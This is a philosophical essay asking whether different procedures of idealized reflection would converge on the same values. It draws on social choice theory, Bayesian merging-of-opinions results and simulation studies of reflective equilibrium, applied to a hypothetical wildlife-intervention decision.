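A defender of convergence needs a class of procedures wide enough that its members could have disagreed, but narrow enough to leave out brainwashing. Selecting the members by their results can guarantee that they agree with the view one already holds. Suppose 21 procedures end at weights spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Ines now leans towards 0.7, and she discards as defective any procedure that ends more than 0.1 away from it. Five remain, and all five favour the programme. If she had leaned towards 0.3, the five remaining procedures would all have opposed it.

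She could avoid this by deciding which procedures count before she knows any of their verdicts. Yet it seemed sensible for her to doubt the assembly when she learned that it would make her give up wild nature entirely. Both policies are reasonable, but they conflict because the second uses a verdict to judge a procedure. The more she lets verdicts influence which procedures count, the less she can learn from their agreement.

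### What makes a misstep obvious

Carlsmith describes the hope that people end up in a similar place however they learn and reflect, "modulo obvious missteps". For a thermometer, a misstep is anything that makes the reading less accurate, such as leaving the bulb in a cup of tea. Subjectivists recognize no independent fact about value that plays the role of the temperature, so a misstep has to be obvious by someone's standards, most naturally those Ines has now.

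Her present endorsement can't identify one best procedure, because she is torn between several. It works better for ruling procedures out. She can reject a blow to the head, for example, without knowing the best way to reflect, because almost everything she believes about thinking counts against it.

But some people would veto too little. Carlsmith mentions people who would happily look at a whirling pattern of pixels that reprograms anyone who sees it, and others who would fix their beliefs early and never inquire again. The objection that they wouldn't want this if they knew more already relies on a better-informed version of them. A zealot, by contrast, might veto too much by rejecting any procedure that involved talking to unbelievers. And whether a reader would veto the novel that turns altruists into egoists depends on whether they decide before or after reading it.

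Perhaps the standards for missteps can improve along with everything else. Abram Demski explores this idea in *Normativity* (2020), while asking how a machine might learn human values. He describes an updating process that includes beliefs about what makes such a process legitimate, and can revise them. Someone who thinks this way trusts the beliefs she will reach through a process she considers sound, but not those a disruption would give her, unless she has a reason to. Ines can therefore call brainwashing a misstep today and still expect her account of missteps to change.

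This describes well how careful people think, but it may not constrain the conclusions they reach. One commenter objected that if a system can revise anything, only physical possibility constrains it. Demski replied by comparing the system to a programmable computer, whose fixed hardware puts few limits on the programs it can run. A fixed core answers the objection, but if Ines's core is as permissive as a computer's hardware, her standards could drift, one approved step at a time, until brainwashing looked to her like education. A stricter core would prevent that by settling in advance some of what counts as a misstep, but she would need a reason to choose that core.

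### Methods that could instil any belief

A subjectivist may be able to exclude some procedures without relying on Ines's opinion of them. The subjectivist can object that the values Ines would get from the fiery speaker, who could talk her into any view, are his and not hers, even though the realist's objection to him is unavailable. If a procedure's verdict varies with the speaker's message but never with the listener's starting desires, it reflects nothing about Ines. Idealized value is supposed to be value *for her*, so this is a good reason to exclude the procedure.

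The subjectivist could allow for attachment to a home town by saying that upbringing supplies the desires from which reflection starts, and that the filter applies only to reflection. But then if someone brainwashed Ines the day before she began to reflect, the desires they implanted would also be among her starting desires, and the filter would not exclude them.

Whether a method passes the filter also depends on how one describes it. The egoist novel passes if the method is "reading this novel", but fails if the method is "reading novels by gifted writers", because another such novel might turn egoists into altruists. Philosophers who judge beliefs by the reliability of the methods behind them face the same difficulty, which they call the generality problem. Debate also fails if it is described broadly enough, because a skilled debater can win for whichever side she draws. The filter still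 excludes the pixels, which could carry any message to any viewer, but few people doubted that they should be excluded.

### Success where answers can be checked

Carlsmith considers a suggestion, which he discussed with Nick Beckstead, to borrow the standards of reasoning that work in fields with right answers. Ines could test her procedures on questions about parasites, cub survival and arithmetic. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions, debate produces 90 correct answers, the assembly 85, and a drugged stupor 50, which is no better than guessing. She should exclude the stupor, because her verdict on the valley depends partly on facts and inferences, and a procedure that handles those badly will mislead her about how to get what she already wants.

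The test can therefore rule out any brainwashing that damages reasoning in general, but not the novel, whose readers know as much about parasites afterwards as before. Nor can it separate a coherent person who wants others to flourish from an equally coherent one who wants them to suffer, since both may get every question right. It also gives Ines little reason to prefer debate to the assembly, because five more correct answers about parasites would not make the weight that debate gives to wildness more truly hers.

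Carlsmith asks why someone shouldn't use accurate methods where accuracy is possible and something else for questions of value. Ines might answer that she wants to think the same way about everything. That is a respectable preference, but it makes the test depend again on what she currently endorses.

### Procedures that approve of themselves

Another filter keeps only self-endorsing procedures, those that people still endorse after following them. It would exclude solitary reflection if Ines spent forty years alone and concluded that she should have talked to people.

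Carlsmith argues that self-endorsement is nonetheless too easy a test to pass. Suppose a process X leaves someone caring above all about Y. She wants people to pursue Y and can see that X leads them to do so, so she has a reason to approve of X. The argument works for almost any X and Y. If someone brainwashed Ines into wanting as many paperclips as possible, she would be glad of it, and she might describe it as seeing the light. A very wide range of procedures would therefore pass, many with little connection to what Ines cares about now.

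The filter may even favour the wrong procedures, because Ines would readily endorse a procedure that made her a fanatic but might not endorse one that left her modest about her own methods.

### Voting on how to vote

Economists have studied an exact version of self-endorsement. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, Semih Koray (2000) asked whether a group that uses a voting rule to choose among options would keep that rule if it also used it to choose among voting rules. A rule that the group would keep is *self-selective*. Voters in this model care only about results, so each ranks the rules by how much she likes the options they select. Carlsmith's paperclip enthusiast reasons the same way when she approves of X because it leads to Y.

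Suppose Ines seats three delegates. Their options are vets on foot (A), vets who drive (B) and leaving the valley alone (C), and they rank them as follows:

| Delegate | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| Three | C | A | B |

If the delegates' voting rule selects A, delegates two and three would prefer a rival rule that selects C, because they both prefer C to A. Most familiar rules go by simple majority when there are only two options, so if the delegates used such a rule to decide whether to keep it or adopt the rival, they would adopt the rival. The same thing happens if the rule selects B, since two delegates prefer A, or C, since two prefer B. So no rule of this kind is self-selective for these delegates.

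Koray's theorem is much more general. It covers rules that treat all options alike and select any option that everyone ranks first. Dictatorships, which always select one particular voter's favourite, are the only such rules that a group would keep against every finite set of rivals, whatever its members' preferences. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025), in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, prove that the result still holds if the rule faces only one rival at a time, as in most national referendums on electoral systems. However, if the voters' preferences always leave some option that beats each of the others by a majority, the rule that selects this option is also self-selective, and it is the only such rule that treats all voters alike.

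Koray's result is compatible with Carlsmith's complaint that self-endorsement is undemanding, because Koray requires a rule to be self-endorsing whatever the voters want, while Carlsmith has in mind procedures that change what people want. If brainwashing gave all of Ines's delegates the same ranking, any rule that respects unanimity would select their shared favourite. No delegate could then prefer a rival rule, so they could keep whichever one they had.

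Self-selectivity is also poor evidence that a rule is good. Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, point out that it holds for the rule that always selects whatever one particular voter likes least. Koray's theorem does not cover this rule, because the rule can reject an option that everyone ranks first. The Borda count is not self-selective, and in one of their examples three voters would use it to make one of themselves dictator.

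Koray and Slinko avoid the theorem's conclusion by restricting the rival rules. Koray's proof relies on rivals that select inefficient options, meaning options that every voter likes less than some other available one. If a society refuses to consider such rules, some non-dictatorial rules are self-selective. This restriction is sensible, but it makes a rule's self-selectivity depend on an earlier decision about which rules deserve consideration. Ines faces the same kind of decision about her candidate class.

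Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, allow a constitution to have one voting rule for ordinary business and another for changing the constitution. They call a constitution *self-stable* if the society would not vote to change it under its own rules. They prove that every society has a self-stable constitution, but that many societies have none that uses the same rule for both purposes. For example, if three of five delegates expect to dislike most new projects, they may end majority rule by voting 3 to 2 to require four votes in future. Ines could prevent this by requiring all five to agree to any change to the rule. But that requirement would also protect a bad rule that four of the five wanted to replace, so self-stability, too, can be easy to achieve even with a bad rule.

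Suzuki and Horita asked whether the choice of rule eventually stops mattering as a group moves from voting on options to voting on rules, then on rules for choosing rules, and so on. They say the regress *converges* if, at some level, every rule leads to the same option. In their example, which fits Ines's assembly, ten delegates rank the options A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. The possible rules are plurality, the Borda count and anti-plurality, which selects the option that the fewest people rank last.

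Plurality and the Borda count select A, while anti-plurality selects B, which nobody ranks last. The delegates then vote on the rules. The ten who prefer A put anti-plurality last, and the other four put it first. Nobody has a reason to prefer plurality to the Borda count or the reverse, so each delegate can rank those two in either order. Suppose four of the ten put plurality first, the other six put the Borda count first, and the four who put anti-plurality first put plurality second.

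| Rule in use | Option it selects | Rule it selects | Option that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | Borda count | A |
| Borda count | A | Plurality | A |
| Anti-plurality | B | Plurality | A |

At the second level every rule leads to A, so the delegates would gain nothing by going higher.

Suzuki and Horita estimate how often this happens in a very large group where each voter is equally likely to have any ranking of three options. The three rules disagree in about 46.5 per cent of cases, but the regress converges in about 98.2 per cent. It counts as converging if some way of breaking ties between equivalent rules leads to agreement. With a further assumption about how voters compare uncertain results, it can't converge on two different options. In the remaining cases, each rule selects a different option. The vote on the rules then has the same pattern as the vote on the options,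 so each rule selects itself at every level. Koray and Slinko give a similar example with 19 voters and four rules, in which every rule selects itself and no two select the same option.

A regress can therefore remove much disagreement even if there is no independent truth. But the 98.2 per cent figure applies to three particular rules and randomly distributed preferences, and Suzuki and Horita contrast this small set of rules with the difficulty of ranking procedures when every possible rule is available. Their voters also keep the same preferences about the options throughout, whereas reflection is supposed to change Ines's preferences, and her procedures may change them in different ways.

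### Agreement through a common defect

Even a well-chosen class of procedures might agree for a bad reason. Carlsmith imagines an idea that is in some sense wrong but takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever those versions do to avoid it. His procedures would then all converge. Further checking might not help, because the idea could take over the checkers too. He doubts that idealizing subjectivism can distinguish being taken over in this way from discovering what is valuable.

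Carlsmith adds that the case seems to conflict with Hume's view, on which a fully informed mind could value anything and no idea should be irresistible to all such minds. That makes universal capture less likely. Milder shared defects are more plausible. For example, all of Ines's procedures might rely on the same distorted memory of the fox cubs, or on a human tendency to think one's latest opinion the wisest.

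A subjectivist could point out that Carlsmith's versions all tried to avoid the idea and regarded it as a danger until it captured them. That attitude may have come from long and careful thought. But convergence in the limit gives it no weight, because a limit does not depend on any finite part of a sequence. If every procedure is captured at stage 1,000, the first 999 stages make no difference to the verdict. The subjectivist could let views from earlier stages override later ones, but then Ines's views at twenty could override whatever she learned by fifty. To avoid that, the subjectivist would have to distinguish a capture from an ordinary change of mind.

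### Independent and dependent witnesses

Agreement among witnesses is most convincing when they are independent. Suppose a juror thinks yes and no are equally likely answers to a question, and each witness is right 70 per cent of the time. If three independent witnesses agree, she can be about 93 per cent confident that they are right, and if ten agree, more than 99.9 per cent. But if all ten are repeating the same newspaper story, and the newspaper is right 70 per cent of the time, she should be only 70 per cent confident.

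Usually she won't know which situation she is in. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the witnesses all rely on one such source and an 80 per cent chance that they are independent. If three agree, she should be about 84 per cent confident that they are right, but if ten agree, only about 73 per cent. Ten independent witnesses who are each wrong three times in ten would rarely all give the same answer, so agreement among all ten suggests a common source. Similarly, if a thousand procedures all gave the same answer to someone as torn as Ines, she might have reason to look for a common cause.

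It is hard to say what independence means for Ines's procedures. Witnesses are independent if, given what actually happened, one witness's mistake does not make another's more likely. This definition does not apply here because, on idealizing subjectivism, there is no prior fact about how much weight wildness should get. The procedures also all draw on Ines's desires, and the subjectivist wants their verdicts to depend on those desires.

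Perhaps procedures are independent if they have nothing in common except Ines. She could test this by removing a suspect influence from all of them and seeing whether they still agree. If they all favour the programme only when she has spent her week with the cubs, their agreement depends on that week. But she could not tell from this test whether the week distorted her values or gave her the clearest view she ever had of something she cares about.

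Independence has a more ordinary meaning when Ines can run only a few procedures and wants to know what the rest of the class would conclude. Even for a subjectivist, what they would conclude is a matter of fact, and a random sample is evidence about it. If a tenth of the class would dissent, a random sample of three procedures would include no dissenters 73 per cent of the time, but a sample of thirty would include none only about 4 per cent of the time. Agreement among thirty randomly chosen procedures would therefore be good evidence that dissent is rare, but if all thirty were kinds of solitary reflection, their agreement would be almost no evidence about assemblies. To draw a random sample, though, Ines must first decide which procedures belong to the class and how many kinds of solitary reflection to count for each kind of assembly.

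## Whether formal models of reflection erase differences in starting point

Nobody can run thirty of Ines's procedures to the end, but researchers can write down simplified rules of reflection, vary the starting point, and either prove where the rules lead or simulate them thousands of times. In one well-understood kind of model, the starting point has little effect on the final result.

### Opinions that merge

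Suppose Ines and her neighbour want to know how often a bent coin lands heads. Ines treats every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Her neighbour has handled similar coins and expects heads about 80 per cent of the time. Statisticians write these opinions as Beta(1, 1) and Beta(8, 2). Someone with opinion Beta(*a*, *b*) expects heads with frequency *a*/(*a* + *b*), as if she had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails, so Ines starts at 0.5 and her neighbour at 0.8.

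They watch 100 tosses, of which 70 land heads, and each adds these to her own imaginary tosses. Ines now expects heads with frequency 71/102, or about 0.70, and her neighbour with frequency 78/110, or about 0.71. The gap has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.013, and after 1,000 tosses with 700 heads it would be about 0.001. Their estimates converge without either trying to persuade the other, because the neighbour's first opinion counts for only ten tosses, which make little difference among a thousand.

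David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this happens with much more than coins. Let *P* and *Q* be two people's probabilities for an endless sequence of observations that both watch. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that the theorem requires *P* to dominate *Q*, which means that every event with probability zero under *P* also has probability zero under *Q*. The person with opinion *Q* can then be certain that the two opinions will merge, in the sense that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the whole remaining future will shrink to zero. If each opinion dominates the other, both people can be certain of this in advance.

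The condition is stricter than it looks, because the events include facts about the whole infinite sequence. Suppose Ines is certain the coin is fair, and her neighbour is certain it lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Both think any run of a hundred tosses is possible. But Ines gives probability 1 to the share of heads approaching one half, and her neighbour gives it probability 0. Neither opinion dominates the other, and no number of tosses will change either woman's mind.

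One person can also expect agreement when the other doesn't. Suppose the neighbour gives a 10 per cent chance to the coin being fair and spreads the other 90 per cent evenly over all frequencies. Her opinion now dominates Ines's. Ines is still certain that the coin is fair, so she is certain that her neighbour will come to agree with her. The neighbour puts the chance of agreement at 10 per cent, because if the coin is biased, Ines will never accept it.

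People can reach a weaker kind of agreement without meeting the condition. *Compatible Measures and Merging* describes cases in which two people's opinions about the near future become close at almost all times. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and the neighbour knows this but Ines starts with no idea. Ines's forecast for the next toss will approach 0.7, which is enough if she only has to bet on that toss. But she will always give probability zero to the long-run share being *exactly* 0.7, so the two will never agree about everything.

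### What could take the place of the tosses

Bayesians treat probabilities as personal opinions that people revise in light of evidence, and they use these theorems to answer the complaint that such opinions are merely subjective. According to Stewart and Nielsen's *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (2018), the answer is that people who start with sufficiently similar opinions reach consensus in the long run if they all receive the same growing stream of evidence. To make the same argument about values, a defender of convergence needs something that plays the role of evidence.

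Each of Ines's procedures could include watching the fox cubs, which would give them shared evidence, like the coin-watchers' stream of tosses. But the coin-watchers also agree that heads are more likely from a coin that favours heads. Ines may interpret what she sees differently under different procedures. Reflecting alone, she may treat her distress as a reason to raise *w*, while in debate she may decide that she was only tired.

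People can disagree about the meaning of factual evidence too. Suppose Ines and her neighbour both think a vaccine is as likely to work as not, and a newspaper reports that it works. If Ines thinks the paper is right 90 per cent of the time and her neighbour thinks it is right 10 per cent of the time, the report raises Ines's confidence in the vaccine to 90 per cent and lowers her neighbour's to 10. They could resolve this disagreement by checking many of the paper's reports against what happened. But it is hard to see how Ines could learn from later observation whether her distress was a reason or a symptom.

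A realist can say that moral intuitions are observations of an independent truth, however unreliable. A subjectivist can't, but she can treat Ines's reactions as evidence about Ines. Suppose Ines has a fixed disposition to side with the animals in 70 per cent of the cases she might consider. Two procedures that start with different guesses about this figure would both approach it as they recorded her reactions to more cases, just as the two women did with the coin. This gives some support to the hope that procedures studying the same mind will agree. But a week with the cubs may change Ines's disposition, whereas tossing a coin doesn't change its bias. If each procedure changes her reactions while recording them, solitary reflection and the assembly are in effect recording different dispositions.

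Requiring views to be consistent and simple might also make them converge, and this doesn't take a stream of observations. Reflective equilibrium relies on these requirements, and philosophers have turned the method into rules that a computer can follow.

### A model of reflective equilibrium

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) models a topic as a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, with a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. An agent's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may still contain a hidden contradiction. Her *theory* is a set of sentences that serve as principles, and it must be fully consistent.

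The model scores each combination of commitments and theory in three ways. *Account* measures how well the consequences of the theory match the commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something that the agent has not accepted. *Systematicity* is high if a few principles imply many sentences. *Faithfulness* measures how far the agent has kept the commitments she started with, and she loses nothing by adding new ones. The overall score is

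Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1.

The agent first chooses the theory that gives the highest score with her initial commitments. Then she keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest score with it. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and his co-authors prove that the process always ends, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations. An agent who follows these rules can't cycle for ever the way Ines did with her convictions about dogs and foxes.

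*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) gives a small example in which an agent starts with three judgments about killing one person to save five. The first is that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters. The second is that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. The third is that a bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to stop it. One principle the agent could adopt is that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies the first and third judgments and contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 on account, 0.35 on systematicity and 0.10 on faithfulness, the agent adopts the principle and gives up her judgment that the bystander may divert the trolley.

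With other weights, an agent might complicate the theory instead. Suppose Ines could end up with a single principle, to relieve suffering wherever she can, or with several that protect wild land in some cases.

| Outcome for Ines | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple principle | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Several principles | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

With the weights from the trolley example, the simple principle scores slightly higher than the several principles, 0.815 to 0.805. With weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, the several principles score much higher, 0.914 to 0.722. The model doesn't determine which weights Ines should use. Subjectivists already found it hard to say why simplicity should count at all, and they must also say how much it should count.

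In the coin example, Ines's first opinion mattered less with every toss. In this model, faithfulness to the agent's initial commitments has the same weight at every step, however long reflection lasts, though reflection can still overrule those commitments.

### Fewer endpoints, but still many

Freivogel used the model to test whether reflection leads people to agree. The main study used 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments connecting seven sentences that had no content. Two agents with random initial commitments reflected on each set, giving 26,000 starting situations. Freivogel counted only endpoints that the model calls full equilibria. In a full equilibrium, the theory and commitments have the highest score of any possible combination, and the theory implies every commitment and nothing else.

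About half of the starting situations, 13,621, led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77 per cent of these led to only one. The others led to several because the program followed both branches when two changes scored equally well. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs, or 27 per cent, both agents had the same one.

Sharing an endpoint is a demanding standard, so Freivogel also asked whether the two agents could combine their commitments without contradiction. Before reflection, 7 per cent of pairs could do so, compared with 31 per cent afterwards. Of the pairs that began compatible, 17 per cent became incompatible through reflection.

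Some of the rise from 7 to 31 per cent may come from agents removing contradictions from their own views rather than moving towards each other. Freivogel counted a pair as incompatible if either agent's initial commitments contained a hidden contradiction, even if the two agents did not disagree with each other, whereas a full equilibrium contains no contradictions.

The measure of similarity is less open to this objection. It gives a penalty of 2 for each sentence on which the agents contradict each other and 1 for each sentence on which only one has a view. Suppose two agents agree on two of the seven sentences, contradict each other on two, and only one has a view on the other three. Their penalties add up to 7 out of a possible 14, so their similarity is 0.5. Average similarity rose modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57.

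The gains depended on the weights, and Freivogel repeated the study with four other sets of them.

| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | Pairs with the same single endpoint | Compatible at start | Compatible at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% | 30% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

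Agents agreed most at the end when systematicity had the greatest weight. They agreed least when faithfulness had the greatest weight and systematicity the smallest, and average similarity then rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. Freivogel suggests that the demand for systematic theories increases agreement because it leaves agents with fewer theories to choose from. If so, the agents converge largely because they share a preference for simplicity, which Ines's assembly might not have.

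In a second study, Freivogel looked for basins of attraction, though without using that term. With seven sentences, each of which an agent can accept, reject or ignore, there are 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 possible sets of commitments, excluding the empty one. Freivogel started an agent from every one of these in each of 30 sets of arguments. In a typical set, about 870 starting positions led to a full equilibrium, and these reached only about 22 different endpoints, so reflection removed most of the variety. Yet across all starting positions, reflection did not rule out any claim, since in all 30 sets every sentence appeared in at least one endpoint and its negation in another.

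Endpoints varied much less when they came from a single starting position. Of 30,879 individual starting situations, only 8 led to endpoints that between them included every sentence and its negation. Ines's procedures all start from her own position, so this result is more encouraging for her than for anyone who hopes that all people will agree.

Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several views, but not every view. That is a good answer to critics who thought the method might produce as many endpoints as starting points. But 22 endpoints are still too many for a subjectivist who wants reflection to fix a single *w*, unless most of those endpoints favour the same decision about the valley.

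The small pool of sentences may make the method look more likely to produce agreement than it is. Larger topics leave more room for ties, which increase the number of endpoints, and Freivogel mentions a detailed application of reflective equilibrium, to a principle about precaution, that involves well over a hundred elements. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants over a wide range of settings. They measured how often an agent reached consistent views, the highest possible score or a full equilibrium, and checked for trivial outcomes, in which an agent ends up with one commitment and a theory of one sentence. The results depended so heavily on details such as the number of sentences and the weights that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about how well the variants perform. These tests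 concern single agents rather than agreement between agents, but they are a reason not to read Freivogel's percentages as estimates for real reflection.

Agents might also come to agree on one part of their outlooks while still differing on the rest. John Rawls hoped that citizens with different religions and moral philosophies could all accept the same conception of justice, each for their own reasons. He assumed that each citizen's wider outlook must support the conception and not merely be consistent with it. Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, tested this assumption with a modified version of the model, whose agents have more limited reasoning. The results fit Rawls's assumption, though Lohse treats them only as a benchmark because the model is so simple. If they carry over to Ines, her procedures could all lead her to favor sending vets in on foot while leading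 her to different views about nature in general, but each resulting outlook would probably need its own positive reason for sending them.

### Agents who start together and drift apart

Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter present a model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* that gives less reason to expect convergence. Their agents consider one case at a time. A case is a list of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features on which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle.

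Suppose, for example, that Ines describes each possible intervention in the valley by four features: whether it fights disease, leaves the ground unmarked, can be undone, and takes only one visit. Her central case is YYYN, a treatment that has the first three features but takes several visits. Her principle is to accept anything that differs from it in at most one feature, which covers 5 of the 16 possible cases. She then considers a contraceptive implant, NYYY. It differs in two features, so her principle rules it out, but it seems perfectly acceptable to her.

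Baumgaertner and Lassiter say she can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, move the principle's centre, or change its tolerance. Her choice also affects later cases. Suppose she next considers a vaccine that takes one visit and can't be undone (YYNY), and she has no intuition about it, so she judges it by her principle.

| Response to the implant | Implant | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the intuition | Reject | Reject |
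| Postpone the case | Undecided | Reject |
| Move the centre to YYYY | Accept | Accept |
| Move the centre to NYYN | Accept | Reject |
| Allow two differences | Accept | Accept |

Two copies of Ines with the same principle and the same intuition can therefore disagree about the vaccine after a single conflict. Allowing two differences also broadens her principle to cover 11 of the 16 cases.

In the simulations, cases had five features, so there were 32 cases and 128 principles that neither accept nor reject everything. Two agents who each picked one of these principles at random would pick the same one less than 1 per cent of the time. Each run had ten agents who did not communicate with each other. Some usually moved the centre of their principle, some usually changed its tolerance, and some responded at random. The share of cases that came with an intuition ranged from 2 to 100 per cent.

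Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed their model so that every agent reached equilibrium. Agents never reconsidered a case once they had accepted or rejected it, and if they postponed a case, they dropped their intuition about it before returning to it. Even so, ten agents usually ended with nearly ten different equilibria unless they had a lot in common. Agents converged much more when they started with the same principle. Averaged over the other settings, the worst results for these agents showed more convergence than the best results for agents who started with different principles.

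Having more intuitions made agreement less likely, because each new intuition may conflict with an agent's principle and give that agent another choice to make. In the coin example, more observations brought the two women closer to agreement, because each toss moved both of their views in the same direction.

Agents often agreed if they shared a starting principle, a usual way of responding to conflicts, a ranking of features by importance, the share of cases they had intuitions about, and the order in which they considered the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would have all this in common. An agent who usually responded to conflicts in one way might respond differently a few per cent of the time, and these exceptions were enough to make agents disagree even when they saw the same cases in the same order.

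In some runs, the intuitions followed a pattern, with a certain feature present in every case that seemed acceptable and in none that seemed unacceptable. The pattern helped when few cases came with intuitions, but made no noticeable difference once more than about a tenth of them did. An optimist would expect reflective agents to find such a pattern and agree on it.

Agents who changed only their tolerance agreed more often than those who moved the centre, since they had fewer principles to choose from. But some of them kept narrowing their principle until it excluded every case, even its central one, so ten agents who had all done this would agree perfectly.

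### Why the two models give different impressions

Freivogel concludes that reflection increases agreement, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that shared equilibrium is surprisingly hard to reach. They disagree less than these conclusions suggest, because they measure agreement differently. Freivogel mostly asks whether agents are closer at the end than at the start. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count how many different equilibria ten agents reach. Freivogel's results also show little convergence by that standard, since the two agents ended in different places in 73 per cent of the pairs where each had a single endpoint.

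The agents in the two models also start differently. Freivogel's agents start with random commitments and are mostly incompatible, so reflection could make them much more compatible. In the most favourable runs of the other model, all ten agents start with the same principle and have not yet judged any cases, so they already agree and reflection can only preserve or destroy that agreement.

Most principles in the second model still failed to overlap under a looser measure. In an appendix, Baumgaertner and Lassiter count two principles as overlapping if they have the same tolerance and their central cases differ in at most two of the five features. The principles that failed this test were not close to passing it. So the rules of reflection must matter as well.

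Agents in the first model can see every sentence and argument from the beginning and search through all possible theories, while agents in the second meet cases one by one and adjust only as much as they must. Simpler theories also rank higher in the first model, but in the second, all principles that fit an agent's judgments are equally good. If Freivogel is right that systematicity increases agreement, the second model lacks what leads agents to agree in the first.

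The rule against reconsidering cases probably matters too. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications favour the method, so real people should find it even harder to converge. This argument is convincing about whether each agent reaches equilibrium, but less so about whether agents reach the same one. If a copy of Ines could return to the vaccine after thinking about thirty other cases, she might undo the effect of an accidental early choice. She might also never stop changing her mind, which is why Baumgaertner and Lassiter ruled out reconsideration. They describe a possible trade-off in which rules that guarantee each agent an equilibrium make a shared one harder to reach.

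An idealized Ines could consider many cases together and would have time to reconsider, so the first model suits her better in those respects. But the second is closer to what she would do if she had to discover new cases as she reflected, since no one can list in advance every thought experiment that might trouble her.

Neither model lets agents talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that communication would help, and they point to courts, where judges roughly agree because they follow earlier rulings. Agents can also influence one another through repeated averaging, which always makes them converge under suitable weights. But judges who follow the first ruling will agree whether or not it was a good one, and Ines's procedures were supposed to agree without copying each other.

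### Starting points, choices and weights

In "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath granted for the sake of argument that each person who followed the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly would reach a single equilibrium, but argued that people who started from different judgments could still end far apart. One might well expect a good method to bring rational inquirers together. Kelly and McGrath proposed that reflection should start only from judgments that a person is justified in holding. A realist may be able to say which judgments those are, but a subjectivist would have to identify them without relying on where reflection leads, and so would face the problem of choosing a procedure again at an earlier stage.

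The simulations support part of this diagnosis. When two agents in Freivogel's study each had only one possible endpoint and those endpoints differed, the difference had to come from their starting commitments, because they had the same arguments and weights. But 23 per cent of the starting situations that led to a full equilibrium led to more than one, so the starting point did not always determine the outcome. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents could even start with the same principle, intuitions and order of cases and still diverge, because they responded differently to conflicts.

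Only this second source of divergence threatens Ines, because her procedures all share her starting point. Freivogel's figure of 77 per cent is encouraging for her, but it applies to repeated use of one procedure with fixed weights. Solitary reflection might give more weight to her original judgments, and debate might give more to simple principles. To test whether such procedures agree, a researcher would have to run the model with different weights for one agent with the same initial commitments, then compare the endpoints. Freivogel used five sets of weights but compared agents only within each set.

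Beisbart and his co-authors proved that if several sets of weights give the same best outcomes for an agent, every weighted average of those sets does too. An outcome's score under an average of two sets is the average of its scores under each, so an outcome that beats all its rivals under both sets also beats them under any average of the two. Ines could therefore establish agreement across infinitely many procedures by checking only the most extreme ones.

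In her invented example, the two extremes disagree. The simple principle wins by 0.01 under the first set of weights but loses by 0.192 under the second, so it wins only in mixtures in which the first set makes up more than 95 per cent. Such a check would also leave out procedures that differ in more than their weights, such as an assembly whose delegates vote.

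## What the reflection of real people shows about convergence

Real people also reflect alone, argue and vote, and researchers have measured some of what happens when they do.

### The order in which people meet cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether people's verdicts on trolley cases like those in Freivogel's example depend on which case they read first. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two cases in random order. One was the switch case, in which someone saves five people by flipping a switch. The other was either the pushing case, in which someone saves five people by pushing a hiker onto the track, or a version in which someone pulls a lever to drop the victim onto the track. Participants rated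 each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

People rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average (slightly good) when they read that case first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read it second. The average rating for pushing changed less, from 5.5 to 5.2. People were also more likely to rate flipping and pushing the same when the switch case came second (45 per cent) than when it came first (24 per cent).

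A plausible explanation is that people who have just condemned pushing the hiker hold that first judgment fixed and judge the switch more harshly to be consistent with it. If so, the effect comes partly from the wish to make one's judgments fit together, which is the aim of reflective equilibrium.

The order effect was about as large among philosophers as among other academics, and no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases. When the switch case came second, the share who rated the two acts the same rose from 26 to 56 per cent among specialists in ethics and from 42 to 52 per cent among all other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

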